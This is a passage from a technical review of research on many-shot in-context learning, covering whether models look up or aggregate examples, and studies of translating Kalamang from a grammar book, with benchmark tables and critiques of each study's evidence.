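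*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences. The prompts had up to 12 examples from two classes, such as complaints and compliments, with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. The class becomes part of the label's key, and the label's identity is its value. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to the labels whose keys match that sentence's class and copy them.

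Gao and Gao moved keys and values between pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18. Moving only the keys of the label tokens in the later layers reproduced 82% of this change in log odds. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class hardly changed the odds. When they instead swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the values accounted for most of the effect.

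They conclude that the model performs a lookup, with no step that resembles a gradient update. The lookup is broader than copying the nearest example, because the units match sentences by class rather than wording and draw on all the matching examples.

The models also knew these classes from training and only had to find out which label went with which class, so the result does not show how a model would learn a new distinction. It also does not extend easily to long prompts. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how much attention each unit gives to matching examples, and it failed at 18 examples. Each unit had a roughly fixed total amount of attention for matching examples, so adding more examples divided that amount further.

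### Shuffling and grouping the examples

The order of the examples should matter little whether a model looks them up or performs ordinary regression on them. Bertsch and colleagues counted how many predictions changed when they shuffled the prompt. On every dataset, the share that changed with 1,000 examples was less than half the share with ten. Part of the reduction may come from higher accuracy, because shuffling changes fewer answers when the model is surer of them.

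Grouping the examples by label had the opposite effect. It made little difference in short prompts, which have too few examples of each label to form groups, but it lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. Bertsch and colleagues infer that the model needs to encode each example near examples with other labels, and that this works only over short distances. That agrees with their finding that very small blocks fail.

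Another possible explanation is that the model repeats the last label regardless of the message. With 1,169 examples covering about 150 labels, nearly 90% of the examples in a grouped prompt have the same label as the one before, and a model trained to continue text could pick up this pattern. Gao and Gao found a related tendency in their models. About two dozen attention units in Qwen3-4B lower the probability of the most recent label, and disabling them left the model biased towards it. Counting how many of the errors in grouped prompts repeat the last label would help decide between the two explanations.

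### Removing the most similar examples

Zou and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks by removing examples. For each question, they made one prompt without the 10% of examples most similar to it and another without the 10% least similar, using BM25 to measure similarity. They then computed

sample learning ratio = score without the least similar examples / score without the most similar examples

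and averaged it over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that the similar examples are no more useful than the others.

Ratios were high for all the classification tasks and for one task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In that task, the model names the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. Ratios were close to 1 for mathematics, summarization, closing sequences of brackets and answering science questions with explanations. Removing similar examples might hurt classification only because this removes the right label, so Zou and colleagues also replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification still had higher ratios than the other tasks.

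They used these results to build ManyICLBench, a benchmark with five "similar-sample" tasks and eleven "all-sample" tasks. Three of the larger models had these average scores:

| Model | Kind of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
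| Llama 3.1 70B | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Similar-sample | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | All-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

On similar-sample tasks, all 12 models improved up to 16,000 tokens. Several began to decline after 32,000, and others after 64,000. On all-sample tasks, many models had stopped improving by 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, and some had dropped sharply by 16,000.

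A ratio near 1 could mean that the model uses every example, as the name "all-sample" implies, but the ratio would also be near 1 if the examples hardly helped. The second explanation fits the table better, since sixteen times as much text raised Qwen2's score by 3 points and Mistral Large's not at all. Zou and colleagues themselves found that on some of these tasks, new examples were little better than repeated ones. BM25 also compares only words, so it would miss the similarity between two mathematics problems that need the same method but share no vocabulary.

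The collapse at 128,000 tokens seems to be a more general failure. Llama 3.1 70B began to repeat itself and made arithmetic mistakes that it did not make with shorter prompts. In one problem, it correctly calculated with a shorter prompt that there are 36 ways to choose two things from nine, but with the longest prompt it gave 42. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on long texts.

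For Banking-77 and Clinic-150, they also tried prompts with only the most similar 10% of the examples. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well with these as with the full set, and removing the same 10% from the full set made both models clearly worse at every length. These models can therefore do without most of a long prompt when they classify. But a 64,000-token prompt holds about 2,700 Banking-77 examples, so the most similar 10% is still about 270. That is enough for a model to compare several easily confused labels, so the result does not show that it copies from a single match.

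### Inferring a hidden rule

Classification is a poor test of aggregation because lookup works so well on it. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) instead used 693 functions from introductory programming exercises. The model saw 4 to 2,048 input-output pairs from a function, but not the function's code, and had to give the exact output for a new input. The new inputs were meant to be slightly harder than the examples, with larger numbers or longer lists, which makes a close match less likely.

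The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, got fewer than 70% right, and most got fewer than 40%. Accuracy often stopped rising at 256 examples or fewer, well before the context window was full. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the follow-up experiments still help show how models use examples.

To find out why accuracy stopped rising, Yan and colleagues took 16 examples and lengthened the prompt without adding information, by repeating either a single example many times or all 16 equally. Prompts with the same total number of examples, all different, gave higher accuracy, and the advantage grew with length up to about 512 examples, then shrank. So four of the five models gained something from the additional examples, but Mistral Large 2 gained almost nothing.

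The two kinds of repetition gave about the same accuracy. If the models had trouble finding useful examples, accuracy should have been lower when 15 of them were buried among copies of the sixteenth. Yan and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off because too much information distracts the model when it combines examples. The experiment makes a failure to find examples a less likely explanation, but it does not measure distraction directly.

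They also put wrong outputs into some of the examples. If a model copied from one similar example, errors in an eighth of the examples would spoil about an eighth of its correct answers. In prompts with 64 examples, accuracy fell only slightly at error rates below an eighth and remained decent when three quarters of the outputs were wrong. This is good evidence that the models combine information from several examples. Training may also have helped, because a model that has seen many programming exercises could recognise a common function despite the errors.

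*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts whose examples fit several rules with prompts whose examples identify just one, on the same questions. Accuracy was higher when the examples identified the rule, and the gap generally grew with more examples. This, too, suggests that models combine the examples to rule out possible rules.

When Yan and colleagues made models reason step by step before answering, most did worse, and the loss grew with the number of examples. Asking for a program that reproduces the examples, which gives a model the chance to state any rule it has inferred, did not help consistently either. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered directly, its accuracy on the 300 functions chosen to benefit most from long prompts rose from 49.8% with 16 examples to 55.0% with 256. When it wrote programs, accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 48.3%, so it mostly could not put what it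 gained from the extra examples into code.

### Counting across a long prompt

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested aggregation more directly. It filled prompts with short texts from classification datasets, without their labels, and asked questions about the whole collection, such as which label was most common or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. Each text was easy to classify, but most models scored below 50% when the prompt was 128,000 tokens long.

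Supplying the correct labels improved the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Their main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant texts and adding them up. Some scores were also low because models left questions unanswered. With 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance in 45% of cases and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, though it got 52.8% of those right.

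Mistakes matter less in many-shot prompting than in this test. Miscounting two texts can make an answer wrong, but a model can overlook two of a thousand examples and still infer the right rule. The results still show that models can fail to combine evidence even when they can interpret each piece, and this is a reason not to assume they use everything in a long prompt.

### A few influential examples

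Accuracy can rise with the number of examples even if only a few of them matter. Suppose five of 100 available examples are very helpful and the rest do nothing. Ten random examples include at least one of the five 42% of the time, and 50 do 97% of the time. Average accuracy would rise smoothly, and an experimenter could mistake this for gradual learning from all the examples.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, found something like this in reasoning tasks. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write solutions to questions with known answers and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They then measured accuracy with many random subsets of these examples and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each example contributed. Finally, they built up prompts by adding examples either from best to worst or from worst to best.

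On three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the best examples led to much higher accuracy than the same number of the worst. For naming shapes from drawing code, about ten of the best examples worked at least as well as 30 of the worst. For resolving ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best worked nearly as well as all 42. On the other two tasks, including shape naming, accuracy peaked with even fewer examples, and adding more lowered it.

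Wan and colleagues used the same examples for every question, so this isn't lookup in the Banking-77 sense. An example that helps with many different questions must contain something general, such as a good method or a useful format. But most of the examples added little or did harm, which is evidence against the idea that models benefit by combining all of them.

Wan and colleagues then used the best examples as a prompt for writing new solutions to all the questions. They repeated the selection and rewriting, and tested each stage on 16 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

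| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All solutions that reached the right answer | 79.6% |
| A selected subset of these | 82.1% |
| Solutions rewritten with that subset as a guide | 84.6% |
| A selected subset of the rewritten solutions | 85.8% |
| Solutions rewritten a second time | 87.1% |

The questions came from the same training set throughout, so better solutions account for much of the gain. Rewriting examples without first selecting the best ones helped less, reaching 82.4% after two rounds. Selection had its largest effect on a task that requires tracking seven objects as people swap them, where it alone raised accuracy from 62.3% to 95.8%.

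### Many-shot prompting with worked solutions

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, argue that models do more than look up similar examples when they learn from worked solutions. Each example has a question, a step-by-step solution, and a final answer. They tested models on mathematics and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, with up to 128 examples. A geometry problem with its solution can be 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example, so far fewer fit in the prompt.

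The gains came mainly in reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. On geometry, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also improved on mathematics. Models without this training were unstable, and even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse with more examples. Zou and colleagues had similarly found that more examples improved mathematics results only when the examples included step-by-step solutions and the model was strong.

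The reasoning itself seems to matter. When Chung and colleagues switched it off, Qwen3-14B scored only 65.76% on geometry with the same 128 examples. But on DetectiveQA, it scored 72.73% with or without reasoning.

They then chose examples by similarity. A separate model turned the text of the questions into vectors, and for each question they selected the training questions with the closest or most distant vectors. On Banking-77, the similar examples worked better, as expected. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the similar examples did worse than the dissimilar examples or the original unselected ones.

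Questions that look alike can need different methods. One test problem gives a right-angled triangle and a line from the right angle to the longest side, and asks for a length along that side. A supposedly similar training problem also has right-angled triangles, but they all have a 60-degree angle. Its solution relies on one side of such a triangle being half as long as another, so the method is useless for the test problem.

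The order of the examples also mattered. Chung and colleagues put the same examples in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. The variation was small in classification, but in the reasoning tasks it grew as they added examples. They suggest that a prompt works like a textbook, in which each topic should lead smoothly to the next. To measure smoothness, they treated the examples as points along a path and added up how sharply the path turned at each one. Across random orders of 128 mathematics examples, orders with more total turning tended to give lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.55). An ordering method that reduces the turns raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points with 64 examples.

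### Whether the worked solutions teach a method

Chung and colleagues conclude that the model learns procedures from the prompt. In their most direct test, they kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example. If the model learns from the solutions, this should remove most of the benefit.

| Model and solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
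|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correct solutions | 57.62% | 67.01% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B, one solution repeated | 57.62% | 65.76% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B, correct solutions | 66.17% | 73.07% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B, one solution repeated | 67.01% | 70.56% | 3.6 points |

With a single repeated solution, Qwen3-8B kept 87% of its gain and Qwen3-14B kept about half. Most of the 8B model's improvement must therefore come from something other than correct solutions, such as the questions and answers or the general form of the prompt. The test set has 479 geometry problems, so the advantage of correct solutions at 128 examples is 6 problems for the 8B model and 12 for the 14B model, and differences this small could be due to chance.

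Accuracy also did not rise steadily between the two end points. With 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2%, 65.8%, 65.1% and 73.1% on geometry, so the whole gain came with the last doubling. GPT-5.2, a stronger reasoning model, stayed between 74.7% and 76.0% throughout. On DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5% to 85.7%, while Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

One experiment is difficult to reconcile with the idea that models learn a method from the examples. Chung and colleagues had models write their own solutions and kept only those that reached the wrong answer. On geometry with 16 examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 35.6% accuracy with its own wrong solutions and 23.6% with the correct solutions supplied with the dataset. Qwen2.5-14B also did better with its own wrong solutions. Chung and colleagues argue that a model understands its own writing better, and that a solution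 with a wrong answer can still contain useful steps.

A simpler explanation is that an unfamiliar style interferes with the model's own way of solving problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with 16 of its own wrong solutions and 36.1% with 90, so the additional examples barely helped. Over the same range, its score with the dataset's solutions rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, still below its score with its own wrong solutions. If so, the choice of solutions mainly determines how much the prompt harms performance. This explanation fits the weaker models best. Qwen3-14B improved on number theory with more of its own solutions, from 89.3% with 16 to 94.4% with 128, although these were not selected for being wrong.

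The evidence from ordering is mixed. When Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new sample of examples, the standard deviation of Qwen3-14B's accuracy on number theory across five orders of the examples was 0.86 points with 16 examples and 0.76 with 128. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, it grew from 0.83 points with 16 examples to 1.58 with 90. Five orders are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

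Smooth orders also did better than deliberately jagged ones at 128 examples in all four combinations of model and subject, but the advantage did not reliably grow as examples were added. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, it shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128. Order can also matter without any learning, since a model that gives more weight to the most recent examples will depend on which ones come last.

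The strongest evidence against lookup is that selecting examples by similarity failed in all three reasoning tasks. This shows that models do not benefit by copying from questions that look alike. But a model could still look up a solution by its method, and a varied prompt is more likely to contain the right method than one full of near duplicates. That would explain why both random and dissimilar examples do better than similar ones.

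Qwen3 had also learned a great deal of geometry in training. The examples may have influenced which known methods it used, or how carefully it worked, without teaching it any new ones. Separating these explanations would require a test with a procedure that could not have appeared in the training data and that no single example states in full.

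## Learning to translate from a grammar book

Language models can partly translate a language that hardly appears in their training data if the prompt contains a word list, translated sentences and a grammar book. The word list and translated sentences provide most of the benefit. The grammar book's explanations help when the model has nothing else, but there is little evidence that they add much to a good supply of translated sentences.

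### The Kalamang benchmark

Garrett Tanzer, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) in 2023 to test translation between English and Kalamang. Google later used Kalamang, a Papuan language, to demonstrate long context windows. Very little Kalamang text is online. *True Zero-shot MT*, an article about the benchmark, adds that Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so knowing another language helps little.

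The benchmark provides a grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and about 400 parallel sentences. Visser wrote the grammar to describe the language for linguists rather than to teach it. It contains more than 1,000 example sentences with glosses, which label each word with its meaning and grammatical role. One of them begins like this, with the labels slightly simplified:

```
bal    se         sor=at         na
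dog    already    fish=OBJECT    consume
```

This part means "The dog ate the fish". A word list is enough to find "dog", "fish" and "consume". To write the sentence, a model also needs to put the verb last and add the ending "=at" to the object. To do this, it could apply a rule stated in the grammar, infer the rule from many sentences (aggregation), or copy the pattern of a similar sentence (lookup).

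For the human comparison, Tanzer spent more than ten hours reading the grammar and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the parallel sentences and the internet for reference. Tanzer did better than all the models tested at the time, the best of which was Anthropic's Claude 2.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) describe several weaknesses of the benchmark in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. There are only 50 test sentences in each direction, and they are short and easy. The human may have learned from some test sentences while translating others. Above all, the original study did not separate the effect of the grammar book's explanations from the effect of its example sentences.

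### How chrF scores a translation

The benchmark's main score is chrF, which compares the character sequences in a model's translation with those in a reference translation. For each sequence length from one to six characters, it computes precision, the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. If the output is "fish" and the reference is "fishes", both of the output's three-character sequences ("fis" and "ish") occur in the reference, which has four, so precision at that length is 100% and recall is 50%.

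Averaging over the six lengths gives an overall precision *P* and recall *R*, which chrF combines as

chrF = 100 × (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

The usual choice is *β* = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A translation with *P* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.4 scores 43, while one with *P* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.6 scores 55. The variant chrF++ also includes single words and pairs of words in the averages, which makes it more sensitive to word order. Scores from chrF and chrF++ are not directly comparable.

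Comparing characters suits a language with many endings, because a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still gets some credit. But a model can also score points without understanding the sentence, because it can copy names and any two English sentences share some letters. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tested models on Kalamang with no material about the language in the prompt. For a sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", one model wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound". A model they trained and tested without such material averaged about 20 when translating into English, so scores near 20 may reflect no knowledge of Kalamang.

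### Scores of long-context models

Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), which could read the whole grammar at once, came close to the human's level in Google's demonstration. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, gave its score as 4.36 out of 6, according to Computer Weekly. Aycock and colleagues point out that Google had the human translator from the original study rate the translations. This person was not fluent in Kalamang and was also rating their own work, so the comparison with human performance is less reliable than the chrF scores.

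Other developers then adopted the benchmark. The table gives chrF scores for translation from English to Kalamang. The first six rows come from *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax, and the last two come from *Llama 4*, Meta's page about the models it released in April 2025.

| Model | No material | Half of the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
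| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

In every available comparison, the material raised the score by more than 29 points. But adding the second half of the book, which lengthened MiniMax's prompts from about 81,000 to 133,000 tokens, helped only three of the seven models tested with it, and the other four did slightly worse. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest scores even though its context window of 10 million tokens was by far the largest that Meta offered, so whether a model can fit a book in its context window is a poor guide to how well it can use the book.

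Translation into English followed a similar pattern. Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.4 with half of the book and 46.7 with all of it. MiniMax used a different measure, BLEURT, for this direction. Qwen-Long's score dropped from 53.1 with half of the book to 32.2 with the whole book, close to its score of 30.1 with no material.

MiniMax's prompts also contained 375 parallel sentences, so these results do not show how much the book contributed. MiniMax found very little about Kalamang in its own training data. Its competitors' models scored higher without any material, so it suspects that they had seen more. That is plausible but hard to establish from scores this low, since models that know no Kalamang can still score differently because they guess differently. Later models are probably more likely to have seen Kalamang in training, because Visser's grammar is free to download and reuse.

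### Separating the sentences from the explanations

Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar's example sentences and word pairs, with their translations, from the remaining text, which was mostly explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, each part separately, the whole book, or other material. They combined the two sets of test sentences, 100 in total, and measured chrF++ in both translation directions. The table gives lengths in words and punctuation marks.

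| Material in the prompt | Length | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Parallel part of the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentences, without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The book's sentences, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
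| Sentences retrieved for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

They conclude that almost all of the improvement comes from the book's parallel examples. The grammatical explanations make up four fifths of the book, but adding them to a prompt that already contains the examples raises the score for translation into Kalamang by only 3.6 points and lowers the score for translation into English by 0.3.

Their headline figure for translation into Kalamang is smaller, at 0.7 points, because it compares the whole book with the glossed sentences. For translation into English, they compare the whole book with its parallel part instead, which gives −0.3. Each comparison is reasonable, but switching between them slightly favours the sentences. If they had used the glossed sentences in both directions, the whole book would still have been ahead by 0.7 points into Kalamang, and it would have been ahead by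 1.6 into English.

The explanations are more useful than these differences suggest. On their own, they raise the score by 11.6 points for translation into Kalamang and 14.8 for translation into English, or about half and two thirds of the improvement from the whole book. The sentences and explanations must therefore provide much of the same information, so whichever is added second helps less. The sentences are still more valuable, since adding them to the explanations gains 11.8 and 6.9 points, far more than adding the explanations to the sentences.

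Vocabulary is the most likely overlap, because the explanations mention many Kalamang words and their meanings. To test this, Aycock and colleagues calculated what share of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt. A linear fit on this share predicted the scores well in both translation directions, and every prompt fell within the fit's 95% confidence interval. They infer that the explanations add no significant advantage beyond the words they contain.

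Vocabulary probably matters most, but the analysis can't rule out a smaller benefit from grammatical rules. The line is based on only a few prompts, so an effect of a few points could go unnoticed. With 100 short test sentences, small differences in either direction could also be due to chance.

The glosses may themselves convey some grammar. Adding them to the same sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, though it lowered the score for translation into English by 0.3. A gloss marks the object of a verb, for example, which could help a model choose the right ending when writing Kalamang. But a gloss also translates each word separately, so the gain could come from vocabulary too.

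Retrieving example sentences scored 4.5 points higher than supplying the whole book for translation into Kalamang, but one point lower for translation into English. For each word in the sentence to be translated, software found five example sentences with similar character sequences, which took up only about 800 words per prompt. As in the classification experiments, a few relevant examples could provide most of the benefit of a long prompt.

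Additional sentences still helped a great deal. With the book's sentences and the word list in the prompt, Gemini scored 34.7 in both directions. When Aycock and colleagues added the benchmark's 400 training sentences, the scores rose to 40.7 into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. These sentences probably helped so much because they come from the same collection as the test sentences and so resemble them more than the book's examples do. When the whole book replaced the book's sentences, the score into Kalamang rose again, to 43.7, while the score into English barely changed, at 46.1. The whole book also restores the glosses, so its explanations may not have caused the gain.

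The experiments don't show whether a stronger model could use the explanations better. Aycock and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose context window was too small for the whole book. The explanations alone raised its score from 2.7 to 3.3 for translation into Kalamang and from 12.5 to 14.3 for translation into English, much smaller gains than Gemini's. The ability to use a grammar therefore seems to depend on the model, and both models date from 2024.

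The prompt also told the models to put the translation on the first line of the answer, and Aycock and colleagues scored only that line. A person who had just read an unfamiliar grammar would probably identify the object, look up its ending and arrange the words before writing a translation. The models had to do this without writing any intermediate steps, which makes it a hard test of whether they can apply written rules.

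### A small translation model trained on the same sentences

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the example sentences from the grammar. This took an hour on a single graphics processor. When translating into Kalamang, NLLB scored 34.2, which was 0.2 points below Gemini with the whole book in its prompt and 7.6 points above Gemini with the same sentences. When translating into English, NLLB scored 28.6, while Gemini scored 33.1 with the same sentences and 34.4 with the whole book.

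Adding the 400 training sentences raised NLLB's score to 38.7 for translation into Kalamang and 36.9 for translation into English. With the same data in its prompt, Gemini scored 33.4 and 38.5. Fine-tuning worked better for translating into Kalamang, and prompting worked better for translating into English. Prompting may have the advantage in English because Gemini already writes English well and only has to interpret the Kalamang.

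How well fine-tuning works also depends on the kind of model. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on the book's sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than NLLB and than Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt. They suspect Gemini's extensive instruction training was the reason. Their results support using a small translation model when cost matters, but do not show that fine-tuning beats prompting in general.

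### Nepali and Guarani

Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with grammars of Nepali and Guarani to see whether the results hold for other languages. Both languages have little online text compared with English, but Gemini's training data included both. The test set was also larger, at 1,012 sentences. The scores are again chrF++ for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Material in the prompt | English to Nepali | Nepali to English | English to Guarani | Guarani to English |
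|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Explanations only | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |
| Parallel part of the book | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Retrieved sentences | 43.2 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 43.1 |

Nothing in the prompt made much difference for Nepali. For Guarani, the whole book lowered the score by 4.4 points for translation into Guarani and 2.6 points for translation into English, and the explanations alone lowered it by about 7 points in each direction. Retrieved sentences raised the score by about 2 points.

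The Guarani result confirms that example sentences are more useful than grammatical explanations, but it is weaker evidence about languages new to the model. Gemini could already translate Guarani to some extent, so it had less to gain from the book, and a long text about linguistics could interfere with the task. By contrast, Gemini started with almost no knowledge of Kalamang, and even the explanations alone roughly doubled its score.

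### Tasks that ask about grammar

Translation may be a poor test of whether a model has learned anything from a grammar, because it depends so much on getting the right words. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks that depend more on grammar. In one, Gemini had to distinguish an original Kalamang sentence from a version with two words swapped or all the words shuffled. In the other, it was given a sentence and its translation and had to write the gloss.

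Gemini again did poorly with the explanations alone. When choosing between sentences, it did at least as well with the parallel part of the book as with the whole book, scoring up to 5 points higher. It scored up to 18 points higher with the parallel part than with the explanations. When writing glosses, it labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the parallel part, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations.

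A different form of grammatical information worked better. Aycock and colleagues took entries from Grambank, a database that describes languages by features such as word order, tense and case, and turned them into a text about English and Kalamang. Adding this text to the parallel part of the book gave the best overall results on both tasks. Accuracy in choosing sentences rose by up to 3 points. Accuracy in writing glosses rose from 45.4% to 46.1%, which was slightly better than the best of five models trained specifically for glossing.

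Aycock and colleagues conclude that language models can use grammatical information if it has a suitable form and the task calls for it. Prompts with grammatical features have a fairly clear advantage over the whole book, of up to 8 points for choosing sentences and 6 for glossing, but much of that comes from leaving out the book's explanations. The evidence that the model used the features themselves is the gain over the parallel part alone, which is much smaller, and the glossing test had only 97 sentences. Adding the same features to the parallel part improved translation by about half a point in each direction.

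### Training a model to use the materials

Models could fail to use a grammar because they lack practice, since ordinary training data contains few tasks that require translating with an unfamiliar grammar. Šnajdr and colleagues tried to provide this practice. They trained two small models on a set of languages, including several varieties of Romansh and seven languages with published grammars, and then tested them on languages left out of the training.

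Each prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, three or five similar parallel sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. The model reasoned step by step before giving its translation. In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote several translations for each sentence, and training made those with above-average chrF scores more likely. The supervised version instead trained the model to reproduce the correct translation.

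On varieties of Romansh that it had trained on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60 after supervised training and 52 after reinforcement learning. On five languages from unrelated families, supervised training lowered its average score from 18 to 9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 27. From English to Kalamang, its score rose from 25.6 to 28.6 with supervised training and to 34.6 with reinforcement learning. Supervised training seems to have taught the model particular languages but weakened its ability to use new material, while reinforcement learning improved that ability.

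Šnajdr and colleagues rewarded the model using the same metric they tested it with, and no human checked the translations. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model learning to write answers that score well rather than translate better. But when they trained and tested the model without any material in the prompt, it scored only 17.0 translating into Kalamang, so most of its ability must depend on the prompt.

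They also removed one kind of material at a time, from both the training and the test prompts:

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Dictionary and sentences | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Dictionary and grammar | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Sentences and grammar | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Removing the grammar lowered the score by only 1.4 points for translation into Kalamang and 0.2 points for translation into English, even though the model had been trained with grammars and could reason before answering. This agrees with Aycock and colleagues' finding and extends it to a model trained for the task.

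The test may still underestimate how much a grammar can help. The software picked passages by how many characters they shared, in order, with the sentence to be translated. When that sentence is in English, this method can favour a passage with similar English wording over one that explains the Kalamang ending the model needs. A better test would give the model the rules that apply to each sentence, so that poor retrieval could not be mistaken for an inability to apply them.

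Studies of other languages have had mixed results. Šnajdr and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe a 2025 study of Manchu by Pei and colleagues in which dictionaries were more useful and neither grammar nor step-by-step reasoning noticeably helped. They also describe experiments by Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) with constructed languages, which a model cannot have seen in training. In these experiments, models did learn measurably from grammatical descriptions. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning greatly improved this learning, but the improvement carried over only partly to complex constructions.

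However, reasoning does not always improve translation. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models, including Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning on and off. It reports that, with one exception for a single model, they translated all nine language pairs better without reasoning. The models had no grammar to work from, so this result does not show whether reasoning helps a model apply written rules.

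### Storing the book in a compact form

A grammar book that stays the same for every question does not have to be in the prompt each time. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced the book's cached keys and values with a much smaller set of trained vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They had the model write questions and answers about short sections of the book as training data. They then adjusted the vectors until the model's next-token probabilities with the vectors were similar to those it gave with the text.

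This allowed Llama 3.1 8B, which can read 128,000 tokens, to use a version of the grammar with 484,000 tokens. It scored up to 11 chrF points higher in translating from Kalamang to English than when its prompt contained only the first 130,000 tokens of the book. It did about as well as when its prompt contained a 60,000-token selection of the parts most relevant to translation, which the benchmark's creators chose by hand. The stored version used much less memory than the selection, but training it took about half an hour on eight high-end processors. The whole book gave no clear advantage over an eighth of it, which is further evidence that most of the text is of little use for translation.

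In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) instead trained the material into the model's weights. They split about 50,000 tokens of grammar and examples into small pieces and had a model write practice questions based on a few pieces at a time. They then trained the model to give the same answers without those pieces as it gave with them. The only outside examples were three sample questions.

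When translating from Kalamang to English, Qwen3-8B scored 15.9 chrF without the book, 19.1 with a compact stored version of it made by Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, and 24.5 with Asawa and colleagues' method. Asawa and colleagues say in one place that their result matches the same model with the book in its prompt, and in another that it falls short. Either way, 24.5 is low for translation into English, because a model can score about 20 without knowing any Kalamang.

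### A million tokens of Javanese and Sundanese

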